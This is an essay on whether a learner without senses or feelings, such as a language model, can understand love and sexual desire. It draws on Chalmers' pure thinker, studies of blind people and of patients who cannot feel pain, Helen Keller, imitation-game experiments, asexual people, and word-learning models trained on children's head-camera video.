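In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) asks more generally whether a being could think without ever having had senses. He calls such a being a pure thinker. It has no sight, hearing or touch, no sense of its own body and no mental images. He argues that a pure thinker is conceivable, for example as a system that thinks only about arithmetic, and that what is conceivable is possible unless there is a particular reason why not.

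Chalmers then looks for such a reason. One candidate is Barsalou's view that all human concepts consist partly of sensory representations. Chalmers thinks the evidence supports this for some concepts, such as "red", but not for "two". Even if it held for all human concepts, it would not show that every possible thinker's concepts are partly sensory, and he notes that Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

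Language models have inputs and outputs, so Chalmers adds a second imaginary being, the pure thinker/talker, which can also understand and produce language. It could think about Obama after reading about him, as Luke did with Peano, and could learn history and science from what others tell it. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses would not prevent language models from being like this, not that they are. He leaves other objections, such as a lack of consciousness or communicative intent, for separate treatment.

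He concedes, though, that a thinker without senses could not fully possess concepts such as "red", "painful" and "loud", and arguably not concepts of bodily action such as walking and dancing. It could have these concepts only as Mary has "red", by deferring to other speakers or by knowing structure, such as which colours are close to which. He allows that it could have other concepts, including those of logic, mathematics, causes, the self, and mental acts such as judging and deciding.

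Love appears in neither group. "Arousal" and "orgasm" clearly belong with "painful", and "caress" with "dancing". "Promise" and "forgive" look more like "decide". Emotions are harder to place, because Chalmers is writing about sensing. He does mention Zoe, a character imagined by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. Zoe is a mathematical genius who has no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotions. She could plausibly understand mathematics, but it is harder to say what she would understand of a love letter.

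### How much of love and sex is felt

Lewis wrote that to have pain and to feel pain are "one and the same", but a person can love someone without feeling it at that moment. A man who is asleep or doing his taxes still loves his daughter. His love at such times is largely a disposition. He would run if she screamed, and he would be miserable if she moved abroad. Love can also be a commitment, which a person keeps or breaks, and a relationship with a shared history. When a woman tells her friend "He doesn't love you, he just likes how you make him feel", she accepts that he has the feeling but denies that it is love.

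Feeling is still part of love. If a husband did everything for his wife for forty years and never once felt tenderness, or pleasure at seeing her, most people would call him dutiful rather than loving. Many of the dispositions that make up love are dispositions to feel something. Raters in a study by Regan and colleagues also put sexual attraction among the central features of romantic love. So a learner who has no idea what any feeling is like misses part of what love is, though it still knows a good deal if it knows when people have these feelings and what they do because of them.

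Orgasm is much closer to the color red. Textbooks describe its physiology, but someone who has never had one and asks what it is usually wants to know how it feels. Sexual desire lies somewhere in between. Part of it is wanting a particular person, which shows in what someone does and gives up, and part is a bodily feeling. Much of what people need to know about sex as an act has little to do with sensation, so someone who has never had sex could teach a good class on consent, contraception or the law of adultery.

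Premise 2 is therefore very plausible if it is about orgasm or arousal instead of love. It is fairly plausible for being in love, but weak for the love of a parent or an old friend, where the feeling is a smaller part of it.

### What would go wrong, and whether it would show

If what people learn by feeling love or desire matters to thought, a learner who has never felt them should make mistakes somewhere. Chalmers doubts this holds for a perfect reasoner. Seeing red might not let an ideal Mary, who already knew all the physical facts, answer any new questions. At most, she might answer the old ones faster. An ordinary Mary might find some hard questions easy after seeing red.

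A language model lacks the complete knowledge that Mary is imagined to have, since what it knows about desire comes mostly from what people have chosen to write down. If novels make first sex sound better than it usually is, a reader who has had sex can correct for that from experience, while a reader who hasn't can only compare the novels with other texts. The inexperienced reader is also at a disadvantage with comparisons that nobody has written down, such as whether waiting for a lover's reply feels more like hunger or stage fright. Someone who has felt all three can answer from memory, but the inexperienced reader has to infer the answer from how each affects people.

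A tester could find real mistakes of this kind. But once someone publishes the answer, a reader can learn it without having the experience. Each mistake would therefore be evidence of a gap in the record, not of something that only experience can teach.

In principle, a simple test can show whether a person knows a feeling itself. For example, a blindfolded person who knows the taste of Vegemite should recognise it when she eats some. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin invented a similar test for colour, in which a scientist called Marianna leaves the black-and-white room for one with unlabelled splashes of paint. Marianna has read everything about red, yet she can't tell which splash is red. De Sá Pereira's Mary faces the same test when she wonders whether she is feeling an orgasm or a side effect.

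A machine that has no feelings can't take this test, because the test requires having the experience without being told what it is. The machine can only be asked questions, and it might answer them as well as anyone who has been in love, without knowing what love is like. That result would be consistent with the view, so the view alone can't support a prediction that a machine will give a heartbroken user worse advice than a friend would. Such a prediction needs evidence about how much people rely on their own experience, and people who have never had a particular experience are a better source of that evidence than the Mary thought experiment.

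## What people know of experiences they have never had

In the twelfth century, the Andalusian philosopher Ibn Tufayl imagined someone rather like Mary. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (2024) reprints the passage, in which a blind man learns his city so well that he can walk through it without a guide. He knows colours only from what people tell him. When he gains his sight, nothing he sees contradicts what he believed, and the two great changes are a new visual world and his joy in it. The English philosopher John Locke expected less of blind people, and thought a blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow might take yellow to be a texture.

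Psychologists have since tested people born blind, and neurologists have tested people born unable to feel pain. If concepts depend on the learner's own senses, a woman born blind should have a poor grasp of words such as "sparkle", although Harnad would accept that she could work out part of the meaning from what she has touched and heard. If language is enough, she should know whatever sighted people's talk conveys and make mistakes where it conveys little. Externalists expect her word "red" to refer to red, however little she knows about it. Believers in phenomenal concepts expect her not to know what seeing red is like, but they accept that she could still answer every question correctly. The experiments therefore mainly test the first two views.

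### Verbs of seeing

In the 1930s the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth called blind people's words for colours and light "verbalisms" because the speakers had nothing to attach them to. People now say much the same about language models. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* rejects the idea that such words harm blind children, pointing out that nobody needs to have seen a dragon to understand "dragon". This reply is weaker than it looks, because sighted children can imagine a dragon by combining things they have seen, such as lizards, wings and fire.

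Better evidence came from Kelly, a blind four-year-old whom the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s. When told to look, she held out her hands. When asked to stop her mother seeing an object, she put it in her pocket. She also understood that sighted people could see colours and that she could not.

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to “sparkle” than meets the eye*, compared blind and sighted adults in much more detail. They asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs, such as "to peek" and "to stare", were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person had 2,041 pairs to rate, which took six to eight hours spread over several weeks. Another 266 sighted people rated some of the pairs online, to show how closely two groups of sighted people agree.

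The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if two groups put the pairs in exactly the same order of similarity and 0 if their orders are unrelated:

| Verbs | Sighted volunteers and online group | Blind volunteers and online group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing ("peek", "stare") | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Giving off light ("glow", "flash") | 0.91 | 0.93 |

So the blind volunteers agreed with the online group about as well as other sighted people did. Both groups of volunteers put brief looks such as "peek" and "glance" together, and long, intense ones such as "stare" and "leer". Both also distinguished lights by how bright and how steady they are. (The researchers dropped "ogle", because most of the volunteers, blind and sighted, did not know the word.)

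The groups did differ on verbs of touch and sound, where blind volunteers agreed with one another more than sighted ones did. Bedny and colleagues doubt that keener touch or hearing explains this. Never having seen anything does not make people's ratings of "glimpse" less consistent, they reason, so a slightly better sense of touch is unlikely to make ratings of "stroke" more consistent. They suggest that blind people talk about touch and sound more. If so, a learner's grasp of a word may depend more on how much she hears and uses it than on whether she has had the sensation, which would help a machine learn about love.

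Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the blind volunteers relied only on which words go together in other people's speech, as in the earlier table of counts for "love" and "sex". Similarity ratings like these predict how people do on other conceptual tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird, and blind people also define visual words well. One blind woman explained that you could sit on a rocking chair and not notice its colour. Blind and sighted people also use the same brain regions when they reason about sentences with these verbs. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* adds that a region on the left side of the brain that responds to verbs reacted similarly in both groups to verbs such as "sparkle".

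Whether the sceptic is right matters less for a machine. If the blind volunteers used only patterns in other people's speech, then such patterns are enough to match sighted people's judgments about seeing. Anyone who denies that matching judgments amounts to having the concept would have to doubt that the blind volunteers have it too, and few people would now say that they don't know what "peek" means.

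### Elephants, bananas and polar bears

Blind people do less well with the appearance of particular things. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards naming animals in Braille or print. The participants ranked the animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Squaring these figures shows that the groups shared 66 per cent of the variation for shape, 59 for texture and about 12 for colour.

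Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape, which is surprising if blind people learn what animals look like by remembering descriptions, because colour was by far the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with a word or two, such as "white" or "black and white", and mostly chose the same words. Their labels for the shape piles were long, varied and not very informative.

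Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. When participants had to say which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 per cent of the sighted chose the parrot, because the other two have long necks and long legs. Of the blind participants, 63 per cent chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that a hippopotamus has fur, as most land mammals do. The same reasoning led 55 per cent of them to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, while most sighted people said skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily. Colour depends much less on kind, since swans, sheep and polar bears are all white.

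In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) then studied what people understand about why things have the colours they do. Barratt (2021) describes the experiments in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Twenty people born blind and 19 sighted people named common colours for 54 kinds of object. Nearly all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. Both groups, however, expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgments about invented objects, such as green gems and yellow spraying devices from an imaginary island.

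Blind and sighted participants also gave similar explanations. About half of each group attributed the colours of things like stop signs to convention, and a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who thought polar bears were black but could give a sensible reason for it. Bedny's group found that blind people most often lacked the arbitrary facts about colour. This is nearly the opposite of the old assumption, which Bedny describes in a National Eye Institute release (2021), that a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

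On average, blind people know that orange is closer to red than to blue, but their judgments vary more than those of sighted people, and some are quite idiosyncratic. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not sort them by colour. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people gestured as often as sighted people for objects they could handle, such as a banana, but relatively less often for animals.

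For love and sex, this suggests that a learner without first-hand experience will do best with facts it can infer from other facts. It can infer that a man whose wife has left him will probably sleep badly, even if nobody has told it so. It should do worse with details it can't infer. A reader who knows that lovers want to be close might infer that they like to sleep in each other's arms all night, but many couples find this too hot and wake up with a numb arm. This is the same kind of mistake as inferring that a hippopotamus has fur. A machine could still learn this particular fact, because people complain about numb arms in writing.

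### People who have never felt pain

Pain is a closer comparison than colour, because love and desire are partly feelings, whereas colour is an outward property that people see. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, can break a bone without it hurting. *Is pain the price of empathy* (2006), by the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues, examines how such people judge the pain of others.

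When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients rated the pain much as other people did. They also recognised pain in photographs and films of faces about as well. But when they watched video clips of painful accidents in which the victim's face and voice gave no sign of pain, they rated the pain lower than other people did, disagreed more with each other, and found the clips less unpleasant. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher ratings, a pattern that did not appear in people who could feel pain.

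The first result favours the view that language is enough. The patients had heard all their lives which things hurt, and this was sufficient for judging descriptions. The third result shows that first-hand experience helps when nobody in the scene has expressed the feeling. For love, an equivalent clip might show a man walking past a friend's house, noticing his ex-wife's car outside, and walking on at the same pace. Someone who has been jealous may wince. A learner who has not must work out from the car and the marriage that the scene is painful, which the narrator of a novel would usually explain.

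In 2009 Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of patients who cannot feel pain while they watched other people's pain. The abstract of his talk on the study, *Can we share a pain we never felt* (CNRS, 2009), reports normal responses in two regions, the anterior mid-cingulate cortex and the anterior insula. Both regions also respond to many things besides pain, so their activity does not show that the patients shared the pain they saw. According to The Psychologist, the results implied that people who could feel pain simulated it in a more "embodied" way. In the patients only, higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions that people use to take someone else's perspective. On this account, most people partly match another's pain to their own, whereas the patients have to imagine it.

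In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, the neuroscientist Marco Loggia, who was not involved in the research, asked how a man can understand menstrual pain and suggested that the same brain regions may make this possible. But that man has had stomach cramps. The patients, too, have presumably been frightened, sick and unhappy, and can use those feelings to imagine a bad experience they have not had. A machine with no feelings would have to rely entirely on inference. Since the patients did well on the verbal descriptions, inference may be enough for many purposes, but the experiments cannot show this because everyone in them had experienced unpleasant feelings.

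### How Helen Keller learned the word "love"

Turing's example of learning without eyes was Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. Her account of learning the word "love" supports his point, but it also shows how much she had to learn from besides sight and hearing.

In *The Story of My Life*, Helen Keller recalls a morning when she knew few words and brought some violets to her teacher, Anne Sullivan. Sullivan put an arm round her and spelled into her hand, "I love Helen." Keller asked what love was. Sullivan drew her closer and pointed to Keller's heart, and Keller noticed its beats for the first time. The answer puzzled her because she did not yet understand anything she could not touch. She smelled the violets and asked whether love was the sweetness of flowers. Sullivan said no. Keller then pointed towards the warm sun and asked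 whether that was love, and Sullivan shook her head.

A day or two later Keller was stringing beads and stopped to work out a mistake. Sullivan touched her forehead and spelled "Think". Keller realised that the word was the name of what was going on in her head, and she tried to find a meaning for "love" in the same way. When the sun came out, she asked again whether it was love. Sullivan replied that nobody can touch the clouds, but people feel the rain and can tell how welcome it is to plants and dry ground after a hot day. You cannot touch love either, she said, but "you feel the sweetness that it pours into everything". Keller writes that she then felt invisible lines between her spirit and the spirits of others.

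Sullivan's definition of love was a metaphor, and a reader who knew only that love is untouchable and makes things sweet might mistake it for perfume. It worked because Keller already had the feeling that Sullivan was explaining. Before she had any language beyond a few signs, she had clung to her mother's dress and rocked her favourite doll by the hour. She had been jealous of her baby sister, and once tipped her out of the doll's cradle. On the morning of the violets, she did not like anyone but her mother to kiss her. She lacked the idea that a word could name a feeling, and she got that from the lesson with the beads. Sullivan's embrace also gave her an example of what the word meant.

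Keller is a poor precedent for a machine that learns only by observation, because she had touch, smell, warmth and affection, and her teacher answered every guess. Her first guesses linked love to sweetness and warmth, which are among the most common metaphors for it, and she seems to have reached them through smell and touch. That would fit Lakoff and Johnson's account, but she wrote the story down about fifteen years later, after reading a great deal of poetry. She warns at the start of the book that in her earliest memories "fact and fancy look alike".

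Critics used to ask what right Helen Keller had to describe landscapes she could not see. In *Midstream*, her second autobiography, Keller (1929) answers that she reasoned by analogy. She noticed the kinds and degrees of fragrance that gave her pleasure, which let her imagine how different colours and their shades charm the eye. A machine can read that colours are to the eye as scents are to the nose, but it has experienced neither colour nor scent first-hand.

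Keller is the best-known case of someone learning about the world through words spelled into her hand, but she did not need an analogy for romantic love because she had experienced it. In a later chapter she describes how a young man who was working as her secretary sat down beside her, held her hand for a long time and told her that he loved her. Her family ended the engagement, but she writes that she was glad to have known what it was to be loved and desired.

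### Passing under questioning

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans adapted Turing's imitation game to measure what people can learn from talk alone. A judge who has some experience or skill sends typed questions to two hidden players, one who shares it and one who only pretends to. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) describes games in which judges could seldom pick out colour-blind people who pretended to have normal colour vision. Judges were much better at spotting people with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind, and people without absolute pitch who pretended to have it.

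All the pretenders lacked the experience they claimed, so that lack doesn't explain the pattern. They differed in how much they had lived among people who talked about the experience. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by people who see colours and talk about them, but few people spend much time with anyone who is colour-blind or has absolute pitch. Collins and Evans call the ability gained from such talk interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to take part in it. Collins acquired it himself over decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. When nine of them compared his answers to technical questions with a physicist's, seven could not decide which were whose and two took Collins for the physicist.

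Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021), in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, tested whether people need to see colours normally to associate them with emotions. Colour-blind men made much the same associations as other men. They connected red with love without seeing red as others do, perhaps because they had seen the two paired just as often, on valentines for example.

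Collins and Evans later ran games in which gay people pretended to be straight and straight people pretended to be gay. Their theory predicts that gay players should find this easier, since they grow up hearing straight people talk about love, dating and marriage all the time. We can learn less about machines from these games than from the ones about colour, because a gay man who pretends to desire women has desired someone, and can answer most questions by changing the pronouns.

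Collins and Evans think that interactional expertise comes from long conversation with the people concerned. They rank it above what an outsider can pick up from a field's journals, since a reader does not learn which published claims the insiders quietly ignore. A reader of love stories could have the same difficulty. So a language model might not pass as easily as the colour-blind man's success suggests, even though it has read far more talk of love than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

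The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger disagreed with Collins about how much of a body this kind of fluency requires. They argued over Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had hardly ever used her hands, but she spoke fluently and knew a great deal from books that others had read to her. Collins concluded that a community's language depends on the bodies its members generally have, but that an individual can learn it with very little body, perhaps little more than conversation requires. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine had quite a lot of body, since it had an inside and an outside and could be moved around, and she had physical and emotional feelings that let her empathise with others.

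Collins seems to be right about limbs and eyes. Madeleine's case is a serious problem for the view that people learn what a cup is mainly by picking cups up. Dreyfus has the stronger argument about love, because Madeleine had the feelings he mentions and a machine may not.

### People who feel no desire, and children before puberty

People who have never felt sexual or romantic attraction are the closest human comparison to such an AI. Asexual people feel little or no sexual attraction to others, and aromantic people feel little or no romantic attraction. People often have one trait without the other. Many asexual people fall in love, and some feel arousal that isn't directed at anyone. An asexual woman who loves her husband has first-hand experience of most of what Fehr's raters included in love, so her understanding of love is weak evidence about what a machine could understand, though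 her understanding of desire is stronger evidence.

Asexual people distinguish wanting to have sex with someone from wanting to date them, wanting to hug them, and liking to look at them. Other people seldom need these distinctions because they tend to feel these wishes together. This suggests that people can think clearly about desire without feeling it. But some asexual people recall believing as teenagers that their friends were exaggerating how much they wanted somebody. They knew the words and understood what desire makes people do, but they took their friends less literally than they should have. A machine could make the same mistake, or the opposite one of taking every love song literally.

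A fairer test would adapt the method that Bedny and colleagues used for verbs of seeing. Asexual people and others could rate how similar in meaning "to fancy", "to crave", "to adore" and "to admire" are, and researchers could check whether the two groups' ratings differ more than those of two random groups. They would have to interpret any difference with care, since asexual people may also have spent more time than most thinking about these words.

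Children before puberty already have some experience of love. They love their parents and friends, and Elaine Hatfield and her colleagues found in the 1980s that even quite young children report something like passionate love for another child. But most of what adults mean by sexual desire comes later, so children are a better test of whether people can understand it beforehand. For *Children's Sexual Thinking* (1982), Ronald and Juliette Goldman interviewed children aged 5 to 15 in Australia, Britain, North America and Sweden. Swedish children, who had compulsory sex education, understood more than English-speaking children of the same age. Swedish nine-year-olds presumably felt no more desire than British ones, so teaching must account for much of the difference. But the interviews dealt largely with facts, such as where babies come from, that a child can learn by being told. They are weaker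 evidence about whether a nine-year-old understands why anyone would want to have sex.

### One missing channel

All these people lack one kind of experience but have most of the others. They can often use a sense they have in place of the one they lack, as Kelly did when she looked with her hands. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, found traces of this in adults. They asked people to memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", with their hands either at rest or behind their backs. Everyone remembered the phrases about taking less well with their hands behind their backs. Only blind people's memory for the phrases about seeing changed with hand position, and it was better with their hands behind their backs. The reversal is hard to explain simply, but the effect suggests that for blind people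 "seeing" has something to do with hands.

Blind people's knowledge of visible things also seems to differ from their knowledge of abstract ones. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes a study in which blind people's brains responded differently to "rainbow" than to either "freedom", which nobody perceives, or "rain", which they can feel. So learning about something mostly from words does not make it a mere abstraction. But blind people who learn about rainbows this way have also felt rain and sunshine, while an AI that has never had a body has no bodily experience to draw on.

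The evidence strongly suggests that people can have a useful concept of an experience they have never had, but it shows much less about a learner that has had no experiences at all. Blind people may be able to form a useful concept of sight because they have touch, and the patients who feel no pain may be able to form one of pain because they have fear and sadness. Researchers have no group of people who lack all of these, and they cannot raise a child without senses or feelings to find out what she would understand by the word "love". A language model is the nearest thing to such a child that anyone can study, although it was trained on more text than any child could read and has never been held.

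## Whether watching is enough: children, video-trained models and robots

Children push, kiss, lie and refuse to share, and they see how other people respond. A boy who tells his sister that he hates her learns something about the word "hate" from her reaction. A model trained on books or films has only records of children doing this and takes no part itself.

The four views disagree about how much participation matters. If concepts need a body, watching should fall short however much there is to watch, and a robot that can act should do better than a model that only watches. People who think language is enough expect participation to speed up learning, because a learner who can ask questions gets the answers she needs, but they don't expect it to supply anything that a large enough record lacks. Externalists think conversation is the kind of participation that counts, because a speaker who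 defers to others has to be able to take correction from them. Believers in phenomenal concepts think participation matters only because it usually gives people the feelings, so a robot that acted but felt nothing would be no better off than a model that only watched.

### How children learn words for feelings

The psychologists Sherri Widen and James Russell showed young children photographs of faces and asked how each person felt. Children began using emotion words in a fairly regular order, starting with "happy", then "angry" and "sad", and later "scared", "surprised" and "disgusted". They used the early words too broadly, so a three-year-old might call every unpleasant face "angry". Children seem to start with two broad categories, good and bad feelings, and gradually divide them into narrower ones.

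In 2010 Widen and Russell found that children aged four to ten named emotions better from short stories about what had happened to someone and what the person did next than from faces, especially for fear, disgust and social emotions such as embarrassment. This suggests that children don't learn emotion words mainly by matching them to faces. The result is encouraging for a machine that learns by reading, particularly since love has no distinctive facial expression. A woman looking at the man she loves may look happy, worried or half asleep. But the children had been frightened and embarrassed themselves, which may be why the stories made sense to them.

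In a 2017 study of people aged 6 to 25, Erik Nook and his colleagues found that younger children compared emotions mostly by how pleasant they are, while adults also considered how much they stir a person up. This change was more closely associated with growing verbal knowledge than with reasoning ability. It's hard to be sure that learning words caused the change, because teenagers also acquire new feelings.

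Better evidence that living among people is not enough comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began to create a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first group grew up with an early form of the language and used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported how these signers did as adults on a test that required very little language. They had to predict what someone with a false belief would do, such as where she would look for a toy that somebody had moved without her knowledge. Most did badly, and younger signers who had learned a richer form of the language did better. Over the next two years some of the adults learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

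These adults had spent more than twenty years among relatives and friends, so participation alone had not taught them to follow false beliefs. That would matter for love, since someone without this ability will not understand why Anna's husband lies about working late when she has already found the hotel receipt. But Pyers and Senghas tested only a small group. The adults also learned the new signs by talking to people, so the result supports the importance of language more than that of silent observation.

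### Live teachers, recorded teachers and overhearing

In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether a recording can replace a person. At nine months, babies who hear only English are losing the ability to tell apart speech sounds that English does not use. Mandarin speakers read to and played with one group of American babies in twelve 25-minute sessions. Afterwards the researchers repeated one Mandarin syllable and measured how reliably each baby turned its head when the sound changed to a similar one. The babies who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7 per cent, about as well as babies raised in Taiwan, while those who had attended similar sessions in English scored 56.7 per cent.

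Two more groups got the same Mandarin speakers, books and toys on DVD, one with video and the other with sound only. They heard more Mandarin than the first group, about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000, but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

Only 10 to 15 babies finished in each group, and telling two consonants apart is much simpler than understanding love. The babies may also have been bored. Observers rated their attention at about 3.5 out of 5 for the live speakers, 2.8 for the video and 1.5 for the soundtrack. If they failed to learn because they stopped paying attention, the result is weak evidence about machines, since a training algorithm processes every frame it gets. Attention may not be the whole explanation, though, because the babies who saw the video paid more attention than those who only heard the soundtrack and learned no more.

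Kuhl and colleagues also mention young songbirds that learned a recorded song when they could play it to themselves by pressing a key. Having some control over the recording may have partly replaced a live tutor. Something similar may hold for toddlers. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff found in 2014 that two-year-olds could learn new verbs from a woman who responded to them on a live video call, but not from a recording of her responding to another child.

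Two-year-olds can learn words that nobody is teaching them. Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan (2001), in *Learning Words through Overhearing*, tested 88 of them. The two-and-a-half-year-olds learned new object names and verbs as well from overhearing an adult talk to someone else as from being spoken to directly. Children just past two did the same with object names, but the result for verbs was less clear.

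*Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video* describes an experiment in which 64 toddlers watched a speaker name an object, either in person or on video, while addressing either the child or another adult. The toddlers were more likely to learn the word when the speaker addressed the other adult, both live and on video. So toddlers can learn a word from a recording of two people talking to each other, which is also what films and novels show. A machine that learns about love from a novel is in a similar position, except that the toddlers had already had two years of conversations and could recognise one.

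Two-year-olds can begin to learn a verb from sentences alone, with nothing to look at, according to Boston University's *Study Finds Toddlers Can Learn Verbs Even in Non-Social Contexts*. "She blicked him", for example, suggests that blicking is something one person does to another. It doesn't show whether blicking means loving or kicking, and a child would need many more sentences to find out.

These experiments suggest that participation matters most at the beginning, and that children can learn more by observation once they have some language. They don't show whether a learner could do without that early participation.

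### Models trained through a child's eyes

A language model skips the beginning, and so did a much smaller model in a well-known experiment. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from a head-mounted camera that a boy called Sam wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. The researchers paired still frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time.

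Their model turned each frame into a vector, v, and each utterance into another, u. Training made the vectors of a matching pair more similar than those of mismatched pairs. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the error for one frame, which in simplified form is:

error = −log [ exp(v·u / τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·uⱼ / τ) ]

The sum runs over all the utterances in the batch, including the right one, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. Suppose the frame shows a ball, and its similarity is 0.3 to "There's the ball", 0.2 to "Eat your banana" and 0.1 to "Love you". If τ is 0.1, the right utterance gets a share of 20.1 / 30.2, or 0.67, and the error is about 0.41. Training adjusts the vectors to increase that share. A second error, calculated the same way, compares each utterance with all the frames in the batch.

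The researchers then gave the model a word and four frames from Sam's recordings, and it had to choose the frame that matched. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time on 22 words, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When they shuffled the training data so that words and frames no longer matched, the score fell to 26.7 per cent. On photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, which looked nothing like Sam's home, the model scored only 34.7 per cent.

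Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reported that the model was very good at "sand" and "car" but no better than chance at "hand" and "room". Vong and colleagues explain that people mostly mentioned Sam's hands when he was playing in sand, so the model attached both words to sand. A model like this might make the same mistake with "love", attaching it to pyjamas and coats if a boy's parents say "Love you" mainly at bedtime and at the nursery door. Unlike the model, the boy can say it back, or say it at the wrong moment, and see what happens.

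The test covered only words for things and places that a still picture can show. Vong and colleagues note that single frames probably make verbs harder to learn, and they leave out the links between words and people's beliefs and intentions. They also acknowledge that the model benefited from what Sam was doing. The camera pointed where he turned his head, and Kennington notes that parents often name whatever a child is already paying attention to. So although the model only observed, somebody had to participate to produce a record it could learn from. (The same is true of love letters.)

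Later work has used more children and far more video. Vong and Lake trained separate models on about 500 hours of recordings from Sam and two other children. On a new test of 41 words, the best models scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest-scoring of these was trained on recordings from a child whose parents often talked about things unrelated to what the camera showed. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same mismatch with a model that first picks out objects and follows them over a short stretch of video, so that it has several candidates for what a parent is talking about.

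*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, roughly seven months of one child's waking life. When tested on 60 common objects, the best model chose the right photograph 81.6 per cent of the time. But its visual system had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Models whose visual systems had learned only from the children's videos did much worse. So a learner can pick up the names of objects by watching, but does much better if it can already see well.

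Frank and colleagues used an AI model to label the utterances, and it classed only about 10 per cent as referring to something visible in the frame. Checks by people suggested that the true figure was nearer 16 per cent. Training on only the utterances it classed this way raised the score to 88.8 per cent. "I love you" would not normally be among them, because love is not a visible object.

Speech that did not match the picture still helped the model learn how words relate to each other. Frank and colleagues compared the model's similarities between nouns with adults' judgments of how related the nouns are. The correlation reached 0.31, and it was higher with all the utterances than with only those that matched the picture. A simple model that learned from the same utterances without any video reached 0.45. The video still added some information that the words did not contain, but even for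 nouns, the words predicted adults' judgments better. Video is unlikely to do better for "love", which cannot be filmed directly.

By their first birthday, children had been awake for more hours than the models' training video lasted, yet they recognised few of the test words. In their second year they improved much faster than the models did with more data. Frank and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including better memory and attention and a growing ability to work out what other people mean. They can't say how much each contributes, so the children's faster improvement is not clear evidence that the models fell behind because they never participated.

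### Robots that build words from movements

If watching is not enough because the learner never acts, a robot should not have that problem. Röder, Özdemir and colleagues (2021), in *The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction*, describe three overlapping stages of human development that they would like robots to follow. An infant first learns how her movements change what she senses, then forms concepts without words, and then learns language by interacting with other people.

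Francesca Stramandinoli and her colleagues showed in 2012 how a robot could get from movements to more abstract words. They worked with the iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, and trained its neural network in steps:

1. The robot learns to connect simple words such as "grasp", "stop" and "smile" with movements of its own.
2. The experimenter defines a new word with old ones, for example "keep" as "grasp" and "stop". The network recalls the movements that go with the old words and learns to produce the same sequence for the new one.
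3. The experimenter uses the new word in a further definition, such as "accept" as "keep" and "smile".

As in Harnad's zebra example, the robot learns a new word from words it already knows, but here those words name movements. Its "accept" is grounded in things it can do, though it never learned the word directly from an example of accepting. The method also leaves out a lot. A woman can accept a marriage proposal without smiling, or smile while turning one down. Accepting a proposal means taking on obligations, which no sequence of movements contains. Defining "love" as "hug", "smile" and "stay" would have the same problem.

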